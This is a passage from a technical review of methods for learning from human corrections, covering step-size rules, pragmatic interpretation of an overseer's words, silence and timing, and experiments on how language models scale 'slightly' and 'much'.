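Regret depends only on the options the robot chooses, and different weights can lead to the same choice. In the laptop example, s = 1 and p = 2 give the same 20 cm distance as s = 0.5 and p = 1. In Jin and colleagues' pendulum simulation, the magnitude-based method also settled on the wrong weights at two of the three push sizes, even though its regret and path error had both fallen to about zero.

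This is harmless when one set of weights is a multiple of the other. But suppose the laptop always sits in front of its owner. A robot that had learned to avoid the person and ignore the laptop would have zero regret until the owner left without the laptop. The regret limit would still hold, since it covers the average over all rounds, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in the first few rounds of a new situation. Jain and colleagues' robot applied some of what it had learned to new groceries and new layouts, but less well when both changed at once.

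Jin and colleagues present convergence to the true weights as an advantage of their method. However, it converges only if the corrections continue, and people stop once the robot does what they want. In the pendulum simulation, the path was right after about 10 corrections and the weights after about 20. The artificial overseer could keep correcting because it detected errors too small for a person to see. The participants in the arm game stopped after about four corrections, with five weights to learn, so they probably left the robot with the wrong weights. The arm's features also covered only its joint angles and motor effort, not the obstacle, so the user would presumably have to start again if the obstacle moved.

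### Learning the step size from past corrections

A third approach keeps an adjustable step and sets its size from the history of corrections. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar introduced the best-known example, COACH (short for "corrective advice communicated by humans"), in 2015. It skips the weights on goals and directly adjusts what the robot does in each situation. The teacher says only "more" (+1) or "less" (−1), for instance about how hard to push a cart. Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, set out the algorithm. It keeps a running prediction H of what the teacher will say in each situation, and its step is

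step = (|H| + c) × e

where e is a basic step size that the user sets and c is a small constant that keeps the step from vanishing. If the teacher keeps saying "more", H approaches 1 and the steps grow. If "more" and "less" alternate, H stays near zero and the steps shrink.

For example, suppose H starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new correction, and c is 0.1. Four "more" corrections in a row produce steps of 0.1, 0.6, 0.85 and 0.98 times e. If the teacher then says "less", the robot steps back by 1.04 times e because H is still high. H then drops almost to zero, so the next step is only 0.13 times e.

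This is a reasonable way to notice that the steps are too small. But COACH takes its smallest step first, when it has the least information, while the benchmark for a single number takes its largest step first. Wout and colleagues suspect that this is why COACH started slowly in their tests.

The new method sets the size of each step by adding the robot's uncertainty about the right action, its uncertainty about what the teacher would say, and a small constant. The robot is uncertain at first, so the first corrections produce large steps. If the teacher keeps saying "more", the robot keeps moving to actions it has no feedback on, so its uncertainty and its steps stay large. If the corrections alternate between "more" and "less", the robot returns to actions it has had feedback on, and the steps shrink. With an artificial teacher, the new method learned faster than COACH on three simulated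 control tasks. When a fifth of the corrections were wrong, its steps shrank more gradually.

The advantage mostly disappeared with human teachers. Four people trained both methods, which showed no clear difference on the two simpler tasks. COACH failed on the third task, landing a spacecraft, because its hand-designed description of the situation couldn't handle so many variables. Wout and colleagues observe that people can repeat a correction when its effect is too small. A person watching the robot can thus make up for a poor step size, which an artificial teacher following fixed rules doesn't do. The step size probably matters most when the overseer gives only one correction.

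### CueLearner and other recent methods

Robotics papers from late 2026 still cite this work, including *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026). In recent methods, a neural network can stand in for the overseer. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) train a network on a few hundred corrections such as "more to the left". Given a situation and a proposed action, the network predicts the direction and size of the change the person would want. The robot applies that change, runs the network on the new action, and repeats until the changes become very small. Unlike COACH, which needs the teacher to supply every direction, CueLearner can correct the robot in situations the teacher never saw.

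The size isn't entirely learned, though. The researchers set a single length by hand for every correction in the training data, except that "already optimal" counts as zero. They used 20 degrees when teaching a walking robot to navigate from scratch and 2 degrees when adjusting one that could already navigate. The network can still learn where to stop, because the corrections on either side of the right action point in opposite directions.

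CueLearner needed about a fifth as many labels as a method that learns from "good" and "bad" on a simplified billiards game, and slightly more than a tenth as many on the navigation task. Learning from demonstrations took even fewer labels for navigation, 50 to 100 compared with CueLearner's 350 to 500, probably because a few demonstrations are enough to teach a robot to head for the goal. These comparisons used artificial overseers. In a final test, the researchers themselves gave 500 corrections in under 40 minutes, choosing between "clockwise", "counterclockwise" and "already optimal". The robot trained on these corrections crossed real obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

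The method is much better at small adjustments than at large ones. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93 to 72 percent, and 500 corrections brought it back to 82 percent. They also taught it to pass obstacles on a preferred side, which it then did 96 percent of the time. In a very different building, corrections lowered the robot's success rate from 68 to 65 percent when changes of up to 60 degrees were allowed. With any change allowed, success fell to 61 percent and collisions rose from 4 to 21 percent. A planner that knew the right directions succeeded 93 percent of the time with no limit on changes, so the robot needed large changes but the network couldn't predict them reliably. This is why the researchers usually cap the total change, though someone must also choose the size of the cap.

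*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) returns to half-spaces but applies them to actions instead of weights. When a person replaces the robot's action with a better one, the simplest conclusion is that the right action lies on the better one's side. This still leaves half of all possible actions, so the method generates extra comparisons around the correction and keeps only the actions that satisfy all of them. These actions can form a cone that opens in the direction of the correction. One setting controls how far along the correction the cone starts, and another controls how wide it is. A wide cone suits an overseer whose directions are rough, and at 180 degrees the cone becomes the half-space again.

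## What the overseer's choice of words, silence and timing reveals

Most of the calculations so far use a literal reading of the ward manager's "too low", which rules out only the numbers below 100. She could instead have said "far too low", given a number, or said nothing. A pragmatic reading also treats her choice of this message over the others as evidence.

### The rational speech act model

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners can work out more than a sentence literally means because they expect speakers to be truthful, informative and brief. The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this idea into a calculation. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes the model in three layers.

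The first layer is a literal listener, who keeps every possibility s in which the message u is true and discards the rest:

P_literal(s | u) ∝ P(s) × truth(u, s)

P(s) is the prior, truth(u, s) is 1 if the message is true and 0 if it's false, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The second layer is a speaker who knows s and wants the literal listener to believe it:

P_speaker(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log P_literal(s | u) − cost(u)])

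The cost is the effort of saying u, and α is the speaker's rationality. If α = 1 and all messages cost the same, the speaker picks each message in proportion to the probability that it would lead the literal listener to give the truth. As α grows, the speaker picks the most informative message more reliably. The third layer is a pragmatic listener, who applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice:

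P_pragmatic(s | u) ∝ P(s) × P_speaker(u | s)

For example, suppose a speaker says "blue" to pick out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. Taken literally, the word fits the first two equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, so the pragmatic listener is 60 percent sure she means the blue square.

### "Higher" when "much higher" was available

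Now suppose the assistant has guessed 100 beds, and the truth is either 110 or 140, with equal odds. The manager can say "higher", which is true in both cases, or "much higher", which is true only of 140. With α = 1 and no costs, the three layers give these probabilities:

| | If the truth is 110 | If the truth is 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "higher" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener's belief after "much higher" | 0 | 1 |
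| Chance that the manager says "higher" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Chance that she says "much higher" | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "higher" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

If the correct number is 140, "much higher" is twice as informative as "higher", so the manager says it twice as often. If the correct number is 110, she can only say "higher". A literal assistant that hears "higher" moves its guess to 125, halfway between the two numbers. A pragmatic one moves it to 0.75 × 110 + 0.25 × 140 = 117.5. If the manager chooses her words more carefully, "higher" is stronger evidence for 110, and the estimate falls to 115 at α = 2 and about 112 at α = 4.

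The inference depends on what else she could have said. If she could also have said "slightly higher", which is true only of 110, she would say plain "higher" a third of the time in both cases, and the estimate would return to 125. It would also be 125 if she had only two buttons, "higher" and "lower". Effort has a similar effect. If saying "much higher" takes enough effort that she says it only half the time when the truth is 140, the estimate is 120. If she never adds the extra word, the estimate is 125 again.

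A pragmatic inference can also favor a different answer from the prior. Suppose the assistant starts out 80 percent sure of 140, and the manager chooses her words as in the table. Hearing "higher" lowers its confidence in 140 to 57 percent, but 140 is still the more likely answer. Scontras and colleagues therefore measure what the pragmatic reading adds by comparing it with the literal reading under the same prior. Here, the pragmatic reading lowers the estimate from 134 to about 127.

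All this assumes that the manager knows the number. In a more general version of the model, the speaker has only beliefs about it, and picks the message that brings the listener's beliefs closest to her own. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2020) uses this to explain why people say things like "around 70". In its example, a speaker reporting how many people were at a party is certain that it was between 40 and 100, thinks 70 most likely, and gives an 80 percent chance to the range from 60 to 80. "Between 40 and 100" is sure to be true but doesn't convey her best guess, and "between 60 and 80" could be false. "Around 70" doesn't rule out 85, and still conveys that numbers close to 70 are more likely.

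A manager with a rough figure in mind could therefore have said "around 120". If she says only "higher", she may know only the direction. In that case she can honestly say no more than "higher", whether the true figure is 110 or 140, so the assistant should take the word literally and raise its figure to 125.

### When the overseer could have said nothing

The manager can also keep quiet. Suppose she lets small errors pass and speaks only when the forecast is wrong by more than 20 beds. The assistant's prior is again a bell curve centred on 100 with a spread of 20. "Higher" now means that the number is above 120, not just above 100. If she speaks only about errors larger than t, the average gap after "higher" is

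average gap = s × φ(t/s) / (1 − Φ(t/s))

where s is the spread, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of it below a given point. With t and s both 20, this is 20 × 0.242 / 0.159, or about 30 beds. A manager who mentions every error would imply a gap of only 16.

The assistant can also learn from her silence. If she has read the forecast and says nothing, the number is probably between 80 and 120, so the assistant can be more confident in its forecast without changing it.

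| Error she lets pass | Chance that she says nothing | Forecast after "higher" | Spread after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 116.0 | – |
| Up to 5 beds | 20% | 119.3 | 2.9 |
| Up to 10 beds | 38% | 122.8 | 5.7 |
| Up to 20 beds | 68% | 130.5 | 10.8 |
| Up to 40 beds | 95% | 147.5 | 17.6 |

The larger the errors the manager tolerates, the more we learn when she says "higher" and the less we learn from her silence. The last column also assumes that she looked at the forecast. If she tolerates errors of up to 20 beds and there is an even chance that she never opened it, her silence reduces the spread only to about 17, not 11.

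A pragmatic reading can make the step smaller or larger, depending on the overseer's alternatives. "Higher" suggests a small gap if she could have used a stronger word, and a large one if she could have stayed silent. The second effect can easily outweigh the first. In the example with 110 and 140, a manager who ignores errors of up to 20 beds wouldn't have spoken if the truth were 110, so even a plain "higher" from her means 140.

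### Reward-rational choice

The same reasoning works when the overseer's message is about what she wants. It then becomes the rule from the rug example, that people tend to pick the option with more reward. Jeon and colleagues call this reward-rational choice. To use it, a robot needs to know what the options were and what robot behaviour each one corresponds to. Jeon and colleagues call this correspondence grounding.

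Grounding is easy for a comparison because the options are already robot paths. It is harder for an off switch, where the person's options are to press it or do nothing. Pressing it stands for the path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the path the robot was about to take. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to its plan being one point better or one point worse than stopping, and the person doesn't press the switch, it should raise the probability that the plan is better to 73 percent (with β, the person's reliability, at 1). This doesn't establish whether some other plan would be better than both.

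Jeon and colleagues treat a sentence as standing for all the paths that fit it. For example, "Do not go over the water" stands for every path that avoids the water. The probability that a person says it depends on the average reward of those paths compared with that of the paths that fit other sentences. This has the same structure as the rational speech act model, except that the speaker is trying to get good behaviour instead of true beliefs.

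What a robot should infer from a push also depends on which options it assumes the person was choosing from. Suppose a robot's cup passes a laptop at 10 cm and its owner pushes it out to 15 cm. If the robot assumes she was choosing between the old path and the new one, it learns only that she prefers 15 to 10, so her ideal could be anything above 12.5 cm. If it assumes she could have made any possible push, then 15 cm was the best of them and is probably close to her ideal. The first assumption suits someone who nudges the robot in roughly the right direction, and the second suits someone who puts the arm exactly where she wants it.

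### What the overseer chooses to mention

When an overseer could correct many things, which one she chooses is informative too. If a user tells a robot to "move farther from the stove" when she could have asked it to speed up, its distance from the stove probably matters more to her than its speed, or is further from what she wants.

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, built this into a learning method. Their system turns both robot paths and remarks into lists of numbers, and learns to do it so that adding the numbers for "move faster" to those for a path gives roughly the numbers for a faster path. To learn this, it needs only pairs of paths and a description of how they differ, not anyone's opinion of which is better. It then learns the user's reward function by minimising the sum of two terms for each remark:

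term 1 = −log P(user prefers the improved path to the original)

term 2 = −average of log P(user prefers the improved path to what another remark would have produced)

Each probability has the exponential form of reward-rational choice, with two options. The first term is a literal reading of the remark. The second is a pragmatic reading, which compares the remark with a sample of others the user could have made.

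In simulations with two robot arms, the two terms worked better together than either did alone. The simulated users chose what to mention based on how much reward could be gained from it, as the second term assumes. The result therefore shows that the second term helps when its assumption is right, but not that people choose their remarks this way.

Yang and colleagues also tested the system on ten people, who taught a real robot arm to take a spoon off a wall hook without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 remarks and made 20 choices between pairs of paths. Remarks took 11.3 percent less time than choices, even including the typing, because users watched one path instead of two. Users also scored the language method 23.9 percent higher on average. Nine found it time-efficient, compared with one for paired choices, but eight found the choices convenient, compared with six for the language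 method. Their ratings of the path the robot ended up with were significantly higher over the whole session, despite a dip between the fifth and tenth remarks.

This is decent evidence that remarks are better than paired choices for teaching a robot, but the users didn't try a version without the second, pragmatic term, so its contribution is unknown. The method also gives little information about step size, because training pushes the vectors for all remarks towards the same length.

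More direct evidence for pragmatic reading comes from a game in which one player steers a robot to collect coloured shapes and the other, who can see what the shapes are worth, sends advice. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play it, then paired 148 new people with artificial learners. The literal learner identified which shapes or colours a message was about and whether it was positive or negative, then adjusted its estimates of their worth to match. The pragmatic learner also treated a message with no clear opinion, such as "pink circles", as praise, and lowered its estimate of the worth of everything the message didn't mention.

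The literal learner got 34.7 percent of the available points. The pragmatic learner got 42.8 percent, close to the human learners' 44.3 percent, even though the humans could also see their scores and the artificial learners couldn't. The pragmatic learner's rules are shortcuts that don't model how a speaker chooses between messages. The second rule would presumably hurt learning from a teacher who praises one good shape at a time and expects the learner to remember the others.

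People also reveal preferences in how they refer to things. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight-booking game in which a user who wants an expensive JetBlue flight can ask for "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight". Both phrases identify the same flight, but the first suggests that she cares about the airline. A model that used only the flight the user wanted picked her best flight from three new ones 52.8 percent of the time. Using only her words raised this to 57.8 percent, and using both raised it to 59.1 percent, so most of the gain over the first model came from the wording.

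Wording can also mislead. Someone who asks for "the cheap JetBlue flight" may like JetBlue, or may just be identifying the flight she wants. Choosing the better of the two simpler models each time, which requires knowing the right answer, would have raised accuracy to 62.9 percent, so there was still room to improve accuracy by telling these cases apart.

### Instructions and descriptions

An overseer can say what to do or explain what is good. The manager might tell the assistant to "raise Tuesday's forecast", or she might say "flu weeks are busier than you think". Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, show that her choice depends on how long she expects the learner to work on its own. They use the example of a guide who advises tourists on picking mushrooms. If the tourist will make H choices, the value of a message is

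value = (1/H) × reward from the next choice + (1 − 1/H) × average reward from later choices

If H = 1, only the patch in front of the tourist matters, so an instruction such as "pick the spotted red one" works best. As H grows, a description such as "spots are worth +1" becomes more useful, because the tourist can apply it to mushrooms the guide hasn't seen.

In an experiment, 99 people gave 2,772 pieces of advice to imaginary tourists picking mushrooms. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting more. An instruction therefore suggests that the speaker was thinking only of the present case, so a learner should draw cautious conclusions from it, while a description suggests that she meant it to apply more widely. A pragmatic learner that inferred both how far ahead the speaker was thinking and her reward function from each message earned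 an average of 0.94 points per later choice, compared with 0.79 for a literal learner. Most of the improvement came from instructions, which a literal learner can follow only when the same mushroom turns up again.

People were also more honest than the model predicted. A speaker who cares only about the tourist's choices should exaggerate, saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1, if that makes a good choice more likely. Participants regularly chose the true value instead. A learner that corrects for exaggeration would therefore discount an honest "much higher" and adjust its estimate too little.

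### The timing of a correction

A person watching a robot decides when to step in as well as what to change. If she lets it travel most of the way to a hole in a board before grabbing the robot, she probably found its early movements acceptable. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested whether a robot can use the timing of a correction to work out where the person wants it to go.

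They used 3,585 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it put blocks into matching holes. The participants believed that the robot was learning from them, although it was following a fixed plan. The researchers trained a network to predict when a person would step in, given the robot's path and its correct goal. They then reversed the prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | time of correction, path) ∝ P(time of correction | goal, path)

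A goal becomes more likely if it would explain why the person stepped in at that moment. For corrections made in the first 90 percent of the path, combining the timing with where the person grabbed the arm and which way it started to move gave a better estimate of the goal than either kind of evidence alone. This could let a robot start helping before the person has finished pushing. When the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the path, the timing made the estimate worse, probably because people grabbed the arm so close to the goal that its position was already a good guide. Timing also added nothing after the person let go, since the arm was usually near the right hole by then.

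Wang and colleagues also found that reward alone doesn't explain when people step in. Earlier work often assumed that a correction becomes more likely as the robot's path becomes less efficient. A network given only efficiency predicted the timing of corrections less well than one also given features such as whether the robot was heading straight for the goal and whether its motion was steady. In an earlier study, the team had found that people step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot looks more competent. How much error someone tolerates can therefore depend on how competent the robot looks, so a tolerance measured on a clumsy robot may be wrong for a smooth one.

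### When the learner misunderstands the speaker

How well a pragmatic reading works depends on how accurately the learner understands the way the overseer chooses her messages. Suppose the assistant thinks that the manager lets errors of up to 20 beds pass, when she actually mentions every error. When she says "higher", it raises its forecast by 30 beds instead of 16. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) then falls only from 20 beds to 19, while the right assumption would have reduced it to 12.

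The opposite mistake is about as bad. If the manager lets small errors pass but the assistant takes her literally, its typical error is 17 beds instead of 9. She is also less likely to correct it. A manager who mentions every error will say "too high" 87 percent of the time after the assistant overshoots, so it can come back down. A tolerant manager will say nothing 77 percent of the time after it undershoots, because the remaining error is too small to bother her.

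Repetition makes a mistaken pragmatic reading worse. Suppose five managers each say that 100 is too low, and none of them would say "much higher" even if it were true. In the example with 110 and 140, a pragmatic assistant triples the odds on 110 each time and ends up 99.6 percent sure of it, even though their answers don't favor 110 over 140. A literal assistant correctly keeps its estimate at 125 and remains unsure.

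Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan analysed mistakes of this kind in *Literal or pedagogic human?* (2020). A pedagogic human acts in order to teach, while a literal one doesn't think about what the robot will infer. As Sumers and colleagues summarise the paper, it is safest to assume that a person isn't trying to teach. In their own mushroom experiment, though, a speaker model that was wrong in one respect was still better than none. Two of the pragmatic learners assumed a fixed horizon, which was wrong for many of the messages. They earned 0.83 and 0.91 points per later choice, compared with 0.79 for the literal learner and 0.94 for the learner that inferred the horizon.

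Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that a literal robot has a problem of its own, which is that people may be unable to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, so she puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted A would always do this, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time. If its prior for A was b, its posterior is

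2b / (1 + b)

If the robot's prior for A is 0.2, its posterior is only 1/3, so it puts its block on top and finishes B. If the person puts her block on top instead, the robot is sure that she wants B and finishes B. Whenever the robot's prior for A is below 1/3, nothing she can do on this turn will get her A.

A pragmatic robot assumes that the person knows how a literal robot would react. Someone who wanted B would do best to put her block on top, because that could only mean B. The robot therefore infers A from a block at the side, and in the limit where the person is perfectly rational, it becomes certain after a single move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this is the best possible strategy in games where each goal has its own distinct signal and signalling has no downside for the person. They also argue that the robot's greater responsiveness gives people more control even if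 its model of them is inaccurate.

People won't necessarily achieve this in practice. Suppose a person places her block without thinking about what it signals, and the robot's prior of 0.2 for A is accurate. When she wants B, she puts the block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds A. Overall, it builds the wrong shape 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the literal robot, which always builds B. The pragmatic robot does better once she learns how it interprets her placements. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only by calculation on this example, so how quickly people would learn this is unknown.

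The assistant can give each kind of speaker a probability, as Sumers and colleagues' best learner did with horizons. If it thinks the manager is equally likely to choose her words carefully or to say "higher" whatever the gap, its estimate in the example with 110 and 140 is 122, between the pragmatic 117.5 and the literal 125. Her past corrections will help it work out which kind of speaker she is. If she has ever said "much higher", a plain "higher" from her is stronger evidence that the gap is small.

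Language models don't seem to be good at learning what a particular speaker means by leaving something out. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) gave three models from 2025 a block-building task with instructions that sometimes left out a colour or a number. The natural assumption that the new blocks match the last ones was always right with one speaker, Pia, but wrong in 8 of 12 such instructions with the other, Lisa. The models saw the intended structure after every attempt. When the assumption was likely to be wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 still made it 92.4 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 79 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70 percent. GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less confident with Lisa, but Claude's confidence barely changed. All three models noticed that Pia was easier to follow, but said this was because Lisa left out more information, although both speakers left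 out the same amount.

In a second version, the models earned 5 points for asking a question, 10 for a correct structure and −10 for a wrong one. Asking therefore scores higher on average than guessing when a guess has less than a 75 percent chance of being right. The best strategy is to ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions, once her unreliability is clear, and never to ask Pia. Gemini asked each of them about 12 questions, Claude asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5 on average, and GPT-5.1 asked almost none. In a similar task, people who asked at least one question asked about 37 percent of Lisa's instructions and 28 percent of Pia's, even though nobody answered their questions.

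## Turning "slightly" and "much" into a step of the right size

People often add a rough size to a correction, as in "slightly darker" or "much less formal". The learner has to turn that word into an amount, and too large a change can leave the result worse than before, even if it is in the right direction.

### When a step in the right direction does harm

Suppose a colour needs to be 10 units darker, and the learner makes it 5 units darker but also 8.7 units redder. The colour is now darker, as the overseer asked, but it is still 10 units from the target. A bigger change with the same mix of darker and redder would have left it further away than it started.

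To see why, let v be the change still needed and u the change the learner makes. The remaining gap is v − u, and the squared error changes by

|v − u|² − |v|² = |u|² − 2v·u

If θ is the angle between the two changes, v·u equals |v||u|cos θ, so the error falls only when |u| is less than 2|v|cos θ. For a learner heading straight for the target, the limit is twice the needed distance, as it was for the cup and the laptop. In the colour example, the learner is 60 degrees off course, so the limit is the needed distance. The best step in that direction is half that distance and removes only 13 percent of the error. Jin and colleagues' point that half of all directions are acceptable, however close the robot gets to its goal, holds only for very small steps.

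### The ColorRef game

*ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to explain how a language model can follow directions well and still end up with the wrong colour. In its game, a model reads a name such as "southern lime green" and guesses the colour. The overseer is a program that knows the target and names up to three directions, for example "Make it darker and more green". The model then guesses again, using the name, its last guess and the new feedback, but it never sees the target. The names and targets come from a website where people make up names for colours. Error is the distance between the guess and the target on a scale where black and white are 100 units apart.

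The researchers played 1,000 games with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. Three rounds of feedback cut the mean error from 42.33 to 22.15, but only 38 of the 1,000 final guesses were within 5 units of the target, compared with 5 of the first guesses. The small number of close guesses is more informative than the drop in mean error, because any sensible learner should improve when someone who knows the answer gives it up to nine directions. The mean error started at 52 for abstract names like "dreamy kiss" and at 36 for plainer names like "dark lavender shoot", but ended between 22 and 24 for both. This could mean that the size of the model's steps, more than its first guess, limited how close it got.

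In a related test, the starting guess for "dull toy red" was only 2.4 units off. The program still sent a correction in a valid direction, and the model jumped to a colour 30 units away. The order of the directions also mattered. "Make it darker, more green, and more yellow" produced a dark blue, while the same three directions in another order produced a dark green. The errors of the two colours differed by 92 units.

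### How far "a little", "somewhat" and "much" move a colour

The corrections in the game had no size words, so Loyola and colleagues tested those separately. They gave the model a starting colour as three coordinates, explained what each coordinate meant, and asked for one change, such as "make it somewhat more red". Qwen moved in the requested direction every time in a first test on 12 colours, and in 210 of 216 comparisons the stronger word produced the bigger step. But the steps were very unevenly spaced, as the medians from a second set of 12 colours show:

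| Requested change | "A little" | "Somewhat" | "Much" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 2.9 | 8.0 | 28.7 |
| Darker | 4.0 | 10.0 | 30.1 |
| More red | 1.1 | 5.1 | 75.8 |
| More green | 1.3 | 6.6 | 30.0 |
| More yellow | 4.5 | 7.4 | 54.3 |
| More blue | 4.9 | 10.1 | 48.1 |

In a larger test on 32 colours, the steps for red were about 1.1, 6.8 and 76.3 units. If a colour needs to be 24 units redder, a step of 76 overshoots the target by 52 units, leaving the colour more than twice as far away as it began.

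To fix this, the researchers changed how the overseer chooses its words and left the model unchanged. The overseer looks up the model's typical step for each phrase and picks the phrase whose step is closest to the change still needed. For a colour that needs to be 24 units redder, it says "somewhat", which should fall 17 units short, instead of "much", which should overshoot by 52. The researchers compared this overseer with one that always says "a little" for changes below 9 units, "somewhat" from 9 to 18 and "much" above that. They also tested one that gave only a direction and one that gave an exact number. Each overseer made a single correction to each of about 2,100 colour pairs, with both Qwen and Gemma 4 12B, Google's model of a similar size.

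| Feedback | Mean error, Qwen3-14B | Mean error, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 11.91 | 8.36 |
| Size words by fixed cut-offs | 12.36 | 11.06 |
| Size words by measured steps | 6.86 | 5.89 |
| Exact number | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The targets were 6, 12 or 24 units away, about 14 on average. So with the fixed cut-offs, one correction left Qwen almost as far from the target as when it started, although it moved in the right direction about 99 percent of the time. For Gemma, adding size words to the direction raised the average error but brought more colours within 5 units of the target (1,400 compared with 924), so the size words seem to have helped with small corrections and hurt with large ones.

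Almost all of the benefit from measured steps came from the 24-unit targets, where they cut the error by about 18 units for both models. At 12 units the two overseers chose the same words, and at 6 units the difference was less than 1 unit. About two thirds of the corrections were identical, and the number of Gemma's colours within 5 units of the target barely changed (1,398 compared with 1,400). The method mainly prevents huge overshoots. It can't produce a 24-unit step towards red for Qwen, because no word produces a step between 7 and 76 units, and Qwen's average error on the 24-unit targets was still 15 units.

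Further corrections help make up for this. In a smaller test with up to five corrections per colour, Qwen came within 5 units of 148 of 200 targets when given directions alone, and came that close to 192 when the overseer chose its words by measured steps. That overseer also needed about a third fewer corrections. All eight of its failures were 24-unit changes towards lighter or greener. In these, the colour had also drifted in ways the overseer hadn't asked for and never tried to correct.

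### Ten words and five amounts

Choosing between two words doesn't help if the model gives them the same meaning. Tabach (2026) tested for this in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The model had to set the share of working time that a company's architects spend on innovation, given the request "Architects should spend [word] more time on innovation". Tabach tried ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", and ran each one 30 times.

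The ten words produced five distinct medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to a share of 50 percent in every run. "Moderately" led to 45 percent, a smaller share than "slightly" did, perhaps because the model took it as a call for moderation. The stronger words led to 60, 65 or 70 percent. Sampling more randomly spread the answers out but didn't separate the weak words.

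The prompt didn't give the current share, so the model had to choose a level without knowing how big a step it was taking. There was also no test of the request without "slightly", so this model may choose fifty percent for any request to increase something, whether or not the request includes that word.

Tabach then stated the starting share, using ten values from 0 to 89 percent. Grouping the answers by starting share explained about 78 percent of the variation in their ranks, and grouping them by word explained about 8 percent. These figures come from separate tests, so they aren't shares of one total. The contrast is partly arithmetic, because the starting shares differ by up to 89 points. Even a model that always added 5 points for "slightly" and 20 for "drastically" would give answers that depended mostly on the starting share.

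The size of the change is better evidence. From a starting share of 0 or 5 percent, the stronger words led to shares about 40 points higher than the weaker ones. From 50 percent, the gap was 5 points, and from 75 percent all ten words led to 80 percent. Some narrowing of the gap makes sense, since a share can't exceed 100 percent and "much more" could reasonably mean a large part of the room that is left. But a starting share of 75 percent still left 25 points of room, enough to treat "slightly" and "drastically" differently.

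The model's behaviour changed abruptly near the limit. At a starting share of 89 percent, the five weakest words always produced a small increase. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change in any of the 30 runs, and the model usually explained that the shares have to add up to 100 percent. "Dramatically" produced no change in 29 of 30 runs, but "drastically" changed the share in 28 of 30, typically to about 91 percent. A manager would probably not expect the choice between these near-synonyms to determine whether the share changed.

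### Separating the wrong distance from side effects

Both of these experiments asked for a change in one thing. A letter has many attributes, and a rewrite that gets the formality right can still make the letter longer or harder to read. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured the two kinds of error separately. They scored texts from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, using fixed formulas, so that each text is a point in four dimensions. With v for the change the user wants and u for the change the model makes, as before, their measures are

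steering error = |v − u|

miscalibration = |part of v − u along v| ÷ |v|

orthogonality = |part of v − u at right angles to v| ÷ |u|

Miscalibration is the error in distance, as a fraction of the distance requested. A model that changes nothing scores 1, and so does one that moves twice as far as requested. Orthogonality is the fraction of the model's movement that is perpendicular to the requested change. It equals the sine of the angle θ between the requested change and the actual one.

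For example, an editor wants to lower a letter's formality from 0.8 to 0.4 without changing its reading difficulty. The model lowers formality to 0.2 and reading difficulty by 0.3. Formality fell 0.2 more than the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The total movement is √(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.67, and the unrequested change in reading difficulty is 0.3, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.67 = 0.45. The steering error combines the excess drop in formality with the change in reading difficulty, giving √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36.

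Chang and colleagues made 2,048 requests, each to change three of the four attributes. The prompts used "slightly" for changes under 0.2, "much" for changes over 0.5, and no size word for changes in between. The scoring used the same ranges, so a model got full credit for any change within the requested range. The team tested four GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, and several versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1.

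Larger models were better at moving the right distance. Median miscalibration fell from 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.46 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects hardly shrank with size in any model family. The lowest median orthogonality was 0.72, for Llama 3.3 70B, an angle of about 46 degrees. By the overshoot identity, a change at that angle leaves 72 percent of the original gap even if its length is perfect. The median steering error was 0.43 for GPT-4.1 and 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.77 for picking levels at random.

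Orthogonality overstates side effects if side effects are defined strictly as unrequested changes. When a user asks for three changes and the model makes one too large and another too small, the mismatch also counts as orthogonal movement.

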